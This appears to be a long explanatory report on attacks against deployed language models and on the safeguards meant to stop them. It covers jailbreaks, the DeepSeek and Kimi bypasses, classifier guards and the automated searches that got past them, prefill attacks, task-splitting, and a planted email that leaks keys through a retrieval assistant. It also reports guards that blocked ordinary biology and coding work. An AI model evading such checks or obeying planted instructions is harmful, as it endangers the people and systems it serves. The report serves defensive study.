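|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
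| Web browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 9 of 129 | 71 of 129 |

Of the coding attempts against Opus 5, 0.56% succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The attacker had trained on earlier models, so the test may favour newer ones.

Resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in coding, but attacks succeeded within ten attempts in more than half of the browser scenarios. Reasoning cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. OpenAI's early results evidently don't establish a general rule that more reasoning makes a model safer.

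With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which include classifier guards, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and ten attempts is a small number for an attacker. In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark, in a test where a guard could hand requests to another model.

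For jailbreaks, OpenAI credits new training techniques with raising the refusal rate on its tests of disallowed cybersecurity requests from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker's potential success also depends on how the remaining failures are spread over the requests. In an outside test of the older GPT-5.2, cited by VentureBeat, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra also resists better over longer interactions.

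All these figures compare whole models, which differ in much more than their adversarial training. They are good evidence that developers can make attacks considerably harder, but weaker evidence about which part of the training makes them harder.

### What proofs can cover

When an attack fails, however extensive it was, a better one might still succeed. Certified robustness rules out successful attacks on a given input, within a stated limit, by proving that no change of that size will alter the model's output.

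Randomized smoothing is a well-known way to get such a proof for images. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise, and gives the most common answer. Suppose that answer comes up with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

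If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee is valid, but it does not cover an attacker who puts a sticker on the object in the photograph. Zaremba and colleagues make the more general point that the noise has to suit the changes the defender expects.

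Text allows similar guarantees if the limit is narrow enough. A filter that correctly flags a certain harmful request can be extended to catch that request when it is followed by a suffix of up to 20 tokens. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if it flags any version. One of these versions is the request without the suffix, so the suffix cannot hide it. This takes 21 checks instead of one and causes more false alarms. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker rewords the request, puts text in front of it or adds a longer suffix, and a customer of a deployed model can do all of these.

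Shi and colleagues judge that formal worst-case guarantees for machine learning currently exist only for small models in toy settings. That seems too broad for image classifiers, since smoothing provides such guarantees at realistic sizes, but it fairly describes language models that must handle any text a customer might write.

A proof that a defence works also applies only where its assumptions hold. MELON, introduced as a "provable defense", runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again, since those must have come from injected text. This works only if the injection has the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker wasn't told about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked and could make the injection behave differently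 in the second run.

Shi and colleagues cite, among other work on fundamental limits, a 2018 proof by Gilmer and colleagues about points spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions. It shows that if a classifier gets even a small fixed fraction of the points wrong, almost every point is close to an error, and the distance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem is an analogy for language models rather than a limit on them, because prompts aren't spread evenly over a sphere and a harmful rewording doesn't have to be close to anything.

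Language models give every token a probability above zero, so any prompt has some chance of producing any reply, including a harmful one. An attacker with unlimited attempts must therefore succeed eventually, assuming that the service samples from the whole vocabulary, nothing screens the replies and nobody closes the account. Many services break the first assumption by sampling only from the more likely tokens. The argument also gives no useful estimate of how often attacks would succeed. If the chance of success were 10⁻³⁰ per attempt, an attacker making a billion attempts a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly fail every time.

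Theorems thus don't rule out a model that is too difficult to attack in practice, but no certificate shows that one exists. The software around the model can provide stronger guarantees. Nasr and colleagues didn't test agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injection can't add an action to a finished plan and their attack was bound to fail in most scenarios. That protection doesn't depend on how the model responds to the injection, but it only suits tasks that an agent can plan before reading the untrusted text.

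## What can a provider do that the model cannot?

A model has access only to the text of the current conversation. It can't compare a request with what the same customer sent in an earlier conversation, check who the customer is, or close the account. The provider can do all of this, and it can run separate software that stops a conversation the model would have continued.

Classifier guards are the best-studied software that a provider can run alongside a model to block attacks. In June 2026, a researcher got Claude Fable 5 to continue after it had refused. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this didn't disable its strongest protections, because its classifiers run separately from the model.

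### How developers train a guard

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. For example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and replies. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

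The 2025 system had two guards. An input guard checked the request before the model answered. An output guard estimated, after every token of the reply, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service stopped the reply. Users could therefore read the text as it appeared, without waiting for the guard to check all of it.

For example, the shop's chatbot should not reveal next week's price of pears. As it writes "Next week, pears will cost", the guard's estimate is 0.05 after "week", 0.20 after "pears", 0.40 after "will" and 0.95 after "cost". A threshold of 0.9 stops the reply just before the price. A threshold of 0.3 would stop it one word earlier, but would also cut off the harmless reply "Next week, pears will be in season".

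Sharma and colleagues measured each part's contribution on a sample of prompts from paid testers. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input guard and 0.5% with both guards. The 14% is low partly because testers often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. Even a model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only 16% of the time.

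A guard covers only the subjects in its rules. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. The reasoning is that a complicated process requires many correct answers. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues took the 60% from their most successful tester. The calculation overstates the strength of the defence because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each.

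### Thousands of hours of testing

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, working an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

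An improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In an automated test with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The figures people usually quote for this defence, about 3,700 hours and one universal jailbreak, come from a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, describes the demonstration. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. The 3,700 hours cover only the 339 participants who passed at least one question, while all participants together spent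 more than 10,000 hours.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were correct. Anthropic also left the guard unchanged all week. However, the number of hours covers only the work of finding a jailbreak, and someone who receives a finished one can use it in minutes.

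### A cheaper guard that reads both sides

Some attacks on the 2025 system exploited its output guard, which checked the reply without the request. If a customer tells the shop's chatbot to call the price of pears "the temperature", the reply "the temperature will be three" looks harmless unless it is read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two guards with one that checks the reply together with the request.

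Disguises of this kind also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less, which would be bad for the defender.

The combined guard needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so the team put a guard that uses less computation in front of it. This first guard checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the combined guard. If it uses a third as much computation and passes on 10% of the traffic, the total is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the computation needed to run the combined guard on everything. A false alarm from the first guard leads only to a second check, so the first guard can be overcautious without annoying users.

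In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's own activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, the team estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe and the separate guard make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

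| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Traffic refused (%) | Serious flaws found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 0.073 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One guard for both sides | 150 | 0.038 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap guard, then expensive guard | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then guard and probe together | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 | 198,000 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. A serious flaw was defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

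Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original did in early 2025 (0.05%, down from 0.38%). The reduction is about a third when compared with the old pair in the table, which the team had tuned more carefully. The 0.05% was measured over a month in which the guard checked real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts.

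The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the old one is weaker than the table suggests. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious flaws on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, where the old rate implies nearly 19, so reading both sides probably helps. But the team changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak also depends as much on the testers as on the guard. The paid testers found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

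### What caution costs honest users

False alarms fall mostly on people who work in sensitive fields, which average refusal rates don't show. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past this "safety margin" still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

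When outside researchers found a way around the cybersecurity guard, Anthropic retrained it. The new guard blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted on Simon Willison's blog, objected that the requests in question were normal defensive work. She argued that a developer can't remove a model's ability to do this work without making it worse at fixing bugs.

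Biologists lost even more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model in June with almost all biology blocked, to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. By August, it had rewritten the rules and retrained the guard, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. That is better for the user than a refusal, but it leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

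Anthropic also tried restricting some requests to Fable 5 without telling the user. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and quicker to build. Hiding the block denies attackers the one bit of feedback that a guard normally gives them. But honest users couldn't tell why an answer was worse than expected, and within days Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. Other critics objected to the limits themselves, including one quoted by Fortune (2026) who argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

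### From single flags to patterns

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes an automated attack whose only feedback was whether an input was blocked. It reports that the attack got past Anthropic's guard for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and OpenAI's for about $210 and 800,000 queries. Many of these queries were flagged.

A better classifier may not solve the problem, because an attacker can run the same search against the new one. UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. An attack that takes hundreds of thousands of queries costs little but is easy to notice. The institute's test accounts were exempt from bans, and it expects an ordinary account would be closed after so many flags, so the prices above leave out a real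 attacker's cost of replacing accounts.

The pattern is much more informative than a single flag because most flags can be false alarms even when the guard rarely makes mistakes. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries, a million honest queries produce 1,000 false alarms. If the same traffic also contains 100 harmful queries and the guard catches 90 of them, only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%, so a provider that banned customers after one flag would mostly ban honest people.

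Suppose one account sends 10,000 queries and gets 5,000 flags. An honest customer sending that many queries would get about ten. If false alarms are independent, the chance that an honest customer gets even 30 is less than one in a million, so false alarms can't explain 5,000.

In practice, false alarms cluster in particular accounts, because a toxicologist's questions may set off the guard all day. An account with a high count is unusual, but its owner may not mean harm. A person can usually tell the difference by reading the queries, since a toxicologist is unlikely to send a long series of nearly identical inputs. This review is expensive and requires the provider's staff to read some customers' conversations.

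Monitoring of this kind can also use signals that are too unreliable for blocking. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on a large model from Reflection AI, using more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. It reduced the service's output by only 0.6%, though it used an extra GPU. Blocking every flagged session at a 5% false alarm rate would interrupt up to 50,000 of every million harmless sessions, but the same signal could still be valuable as one input to an account's record.

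An attacker can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent and assemble the answers elsewhere. Counting flags doesn't catch this, because none of the questions triggers a flag. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a provider can detect the attack only by comparing separate conversations.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors that follow an agent's work step by step, using about 6,200 transcripts. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing scored 0.95 at detecting split-up requests and 0.99 at detecting prompt injections, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on injections. An injected command to send an email can look innocent, so it makes sense to check whether the agent is doing something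 its user never asked for.

All of the monitors were poor at identifying when a split-up request became harmful. An early alarm interrupts legitimate work, and an alarm raised after an agent has sent out stolen data cannot prevent the theft. The scores may overstate how well the monitors would perform on real traffic, because a language model wrote much of the test material, including the agents' replies.

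### Bans, rate limits and identity checks

Banning accounts that the monitoring repeatedly flags forces an attacker to keep opening new ones. Suppose a guard flags half of an attacker's 660,000 queries, and the provider closes each account at its 30th flag. The attacker then needs about 11,000 accounts. Bans also affect honest testers, such as Limbach's team, which OpenAI suspended, and can suddenly cut off a business whose product is built on the API.

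Rate limits slow a search without requiring the provider to decide whether it is malicious. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would take almost 22 months to send 660,000. But large customers legitimately send far more than 1,000 a day, so a provider has to raise the limit for some accounts, which makes those accounts more attractive to steal. Rate limits also do little against an existing jailbreak, which may need only one query.

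Both measures depend on how hard it is to get another account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor can't recognize a pattern spread over accounts that the provider can't connect. *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI requires organizations that use its API to verify themselves with an identity document. Each document can verify only one organization in 90 days, which is meant to stop people from stockpiling and reselling accounts. If every account in the example needed its own verification, the attacker would have to find 11,000 documents or wait for years. Stolen or rented identities would make this easier, but they also cost money.

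These checks require honest users to give up some privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a policy under which Anthropic may ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. The company said that this applied to a small number of flagged accounts and let their owners appeal instead of losing access. People can't replace their faces after a leak as they can a password, and users had already criticized Persona, the firm that carries out the checks, over how long it keeps data.

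A provider also learns only some facts about a user by verifying their identity. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

### Trusted access

Identity checks can also let honest users do more. A request to break into a computer may come from a criminal or from a specialist the owner hired to test it, and the model may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Anthropic lists such testing among the activities that Fable 5 blocks until the company can better limit access to people it trusts.

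Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes one way to keep strict safeguards for the public without shutting out every defender. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to the company's strongest models, with less blocking than ordinary customers face. The general models still block most cybersecurity work.

Vetting customers disadvantages people who can't easily prove what they do, such as students, independent researchers and small firms. Applicants have to reveal more about their work than other customers do, and whoever approves them gains a lot of power. O'Brien (2026) reports an extreme case in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In June, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the US administration had approved, though OpenAI said this shouldn't become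 the long-term default.

Trusted access also makes approved customers' accounts valuable targets. Someone who steals one of their logins faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user does, so providers need to monitor these accounts as well. The published descriptions explain who can get access, but they don't show how often approved accounts are misused.

### Closing off features and paying for flaws

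A provider can restrict the API features that most help attackers, such as logprobs and reported training losses. It can also stop customers from writing the beginning of the model's reply, a feature that Andriushchenko and colleagues used to attack several Claude models. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding, from its own tests of Claude 4, that such openings sometimes produced harmful behaviour. Anthropic's chat website didn't offer the feature.

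Removing this feature from the API does not reduce users' privacy, but developers lose a convenient way to make a reply start in a particular format, for example as a table that their software can read. The protection is also narrow, because attackers can switch to methods that use only ordinary text, such as Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws before someone exploits them. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme for the classifiers and $55,000 to the four winners of the public demonstration. The first programme revealed that the service sometimes sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, a flaw that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened another programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

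Bounties have almost no effect on ordinary users, unless the resulting repairs cause more false alarms. They are less reliable as a measure of safety, because the best attackers may not take part, and a tester who is paid for an attack that extracts half the detail an unguarded model would give has little reason to look for a stronger one. A provider also has to keep its monitoring from banning the testers it is paying.

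### When anyone can download the model

These measures work because customers can reach the model only through the provider. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still run guards and probes, check identities and close accounts, but users can move to a less careful host or run the model themselves. On their own computers, they can leave out the guard, write the beginning of the model's replies and make as many attempts as their hardware allows, without anyone else having a record. A bug bounty can still find flaws, but the developer can fix them only in later versions, because the old copies remain in circulation.

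Open models also limit what a closed model's guard can achieve. Anthropic examined the technique that had got past Fable 5's guard and found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Blocking those requests on Fable 5 inconvenienced honest programmers but withheld little from an attacker who could download Kimi. A guard is most useful for abilities that no open model has yet, and those abilities change with each new release.

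The developer of a closed model can also withhold the model if its guard isn't good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Withholding a model also keeps it from honest users, and a developer can no longer do so once the weights are public.

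## What has been shown against deployed systems, and how serious is it?

A developer that holds back a model because its guard is too weak has to decide how strong the guard needs to be, which depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. "Jailbreak" can mean a trick that gets a model to swear or one that gets it to help with a chemical weapon, so the number of jailbreaks found in a model is a poor measure of the danger.

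A universal jailbreak is more serious than a narrow one, which unlocks only one kind of answer. To be serious, a jailbreak also has to produce answers that are harmful and detailed enough to use. The attacker gains only what they couldn't have got elsewhere. For example, a customer who tricks a shop's chatbot into revealing next week's price of pears gains nothing if the shop has already posted it in its window. Skill and cost affect how many people can carry out the attack. Some weaknesses last only until the provider updates a filter, while others last as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

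Anthropic has turned some of these considerations into a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale scores a technique on four axes:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

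The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A technique that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools is automatically rated level 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

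That is reasonable for Log4Shell, since defenders have the scanners too. It is less reassuring when another company releases a capable model with a weak guard. The comparison then changes, so new jailbreaks of other models score lower even though attackers can do more than before. The scale also has no axis for how long a weakness lasts, although graders can raise the level if the developer has no quick fix. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, which is a good reason for outsiders to do some of the grading.

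### Minutes, hours and dollars

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on leading models, beginning in November 2023. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) said his team took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Davies said his team had nevertheless jailbroken every model it had tried.

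The ratio probably overstates the improvement. Davies's team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes mostly measure how long it takes to reuse an attack. The second model presumably required new work. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

How long a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. This would fit with developers building their strongest safeguards around a few subjects and relying on the model's own refusals for the rest. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

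In February 2026, UK AISI published the automated attack that got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's guards by learning only whether the service had blocked each input. Four months later, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing the model. The British finding that every system tested was vulnerable is consistent with this, because it is older and refers to "some form of bypass", which includes narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's result suggests that by mid-2026 a universal jailbreak of the best-defended model took much more than one specialist's working day.

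For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI estimates anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for them this way would cost more than $14,000.

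These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 applies only to FAR.AI's toolkit, and a different method could be much cheaper. UK AISI's attack in February cost a few hundred dollars in queries, but it was against older guards, and that figure excludes the cost of replacing banned accounts.

Developers themselves now spend far more than that looking for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which may be partly why FAR.AI's toolkit found none.

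### Two models that refused almost everything

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, through the company's own API. They asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they asked directly, the model refused every request. They then tried three attacks, none of which required much knowledge of machine learning:

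| Attack | Success rate (%) | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that was already public | 100 | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A new handwritten prompt | 99.6 | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| A prepared opening for the reply | 99.6 | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the reply |

The most effective attack took the least work. Someone had posted it on social media as an attack on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek had therefore released the new model without fixing a weakness that was already public.

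By most of the criteria, this result is serious. The jailbreak was universal, since one fixed text worked on every subject, and it required almost no skill or money. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude Opus 4 under the disguises Anthropic's testers used. The weakness will persist in every copy people have downloaded.

It is less clear how much harm the answers could do. A model that still does well on biology tests can probably answer harmful questions accurately, but accuracy doesn't show how much closer those answers would bring someone to a weapon. That also depends on what the person could have found in a library or got from another model.

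*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) found the same contrast in another Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the team used one short, fixed text to exploit shallow safety training.

The model with the weakest safeguards may also be less able to help an attacker. FAR.AI's argument that everyone's security depends on the weakest model within reach, since an attacker who fails on one model will try another, is therefore only partly true. NIST, the US standards institute, published an evaluation of the earlier Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average,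 while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

A 32-step attack of this kind would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An attacker who can already use Kimi K3 would gain about 11 more steps by jailbreaking one of the better-defended models.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Whether help was available anyway became a political question in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

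On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order led Anthropic to cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a letter that cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped shortly before 10 p.m. in Washington, less than five hours after the order arrived.

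The alarm came from a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic shared a copy with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, to get her opinion. She said the company wasn't paying her. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, in several manual steps.

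Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work and told The Atlantic it was "the model working as intended". Programmers constantly ask models to repair code, and careful programmers test whether the repair worked.

Anthropic called the technique a narrow bypass that exposed no ability specific to Mythos. Weaker models besides Kimi K2.7 also matched Fable 5's results. Every model Anthropic tested could write the report's one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, inexpensive model.

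The defensive and offensive descriptions can both be accurate, because a script that tests a repair usually has to try to exploit the flaw, and so can also show an attacker how to exploit it. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 classify finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk work that the guard should block. Anthropic called the Amazon case borderline.

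The draft scale puts a technique at level 0 if it only gets results that other models can match, because it adds nothing to attackers' existing tools. This is a strong argument about the examples in the report, but it doesn't show what the technique could do on other code. The examples Moussouris described used flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with a guard around it, so the bypass would have been much more serious if the same rewording had also worked on code with flaws that only Mythos can find. One could test this by running the technique on such code and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5 and weaker models.

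Anthropic also objected to the government's response. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. The claim about safeguards is consistent with UK AISI's record. But the argument supports a severity threshold, and companies and governments had not agreed on one.

The government's reasoning is harder to judge, because the detailed accounts come from Anthropic and from people who had spoken to the company or the administration. An unnamed source told Axios, in a passage Willison quotes, that the matter might depend on Anthropic's attitude if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible.

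On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained guard. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old guard was already good by the field's standards when the government ordered the suspension.

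Fable 5's customers lost access for almost three weeks because of a bypass in which researchers reworded a request in plain English. The researchers did not use gradients, a surrogate model or a score to optimize the input. A filter that catches unreadable suffixes or long series of similar queries would not have helped.

### Slowing a service and hijacking an assistant

*ThinkTrap*, published in December 2025, describes optimized inputs that make a model generate text for an extremely long time. In its experiments, fewer than ten requests a minute reduced a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. That would be serious for a small company that runs a model on one server. A large provider spreads its traffic over many machines, so the attacker would need many accounts, and the service would recover once the requests stopped.

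*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, from January 2026, concerns assistants that search documents before they answer. An attacker can plant an instruction in one of those documents, but it has no effect unless the search selects that document. The paper showed that an attacker can reliably get the planted text selected. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made a system built on GPT-4o leak login keys more than 80% of the time.

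Anthropic's scale is a poor fit for prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to learn anything from the model. The attacker gains access to whatever the victim's assistant can reach. A successful injection is nearly harmless against an assistant that has no private data and can't send messages, but the same text could be disastrous for a company whose assistant can read every employee's mail. The operator can therefore reduce the harm by restricting what the assistant can do, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

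GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer models Anthropic tested resist planted instructions far better. But the selection step depends on the search system, so improving the chat model alone doesn't fix that step.

### What real attackers have used

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, and they stopped once they had shown that the attack was possible. A criminal would also have to use what the attack produced. Someone with a detailed answer about a weapon still has to obtain materials and do practical work, while a working exploit or a stolen password can cause harm immediately. Laboratory success rates are therefore a better measure of real danger for cyberattacks and prompt injection than for weapons.

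There is good evidence that people misuse deployed models. FAR.AI states in its leaderboard announcement that models have already helped people plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop exploits. FAR.AI doesn't explain how they got that help, so these cases aren't evidence that they used jailbreaks, let alone optimized ones. Models also answer many questions without any jailbreak when the wording doesn't reveal the asker's purpose.

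In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. The hackers got past the model's refusals using plain language. They divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and claimed to work for a legitimate security firm.

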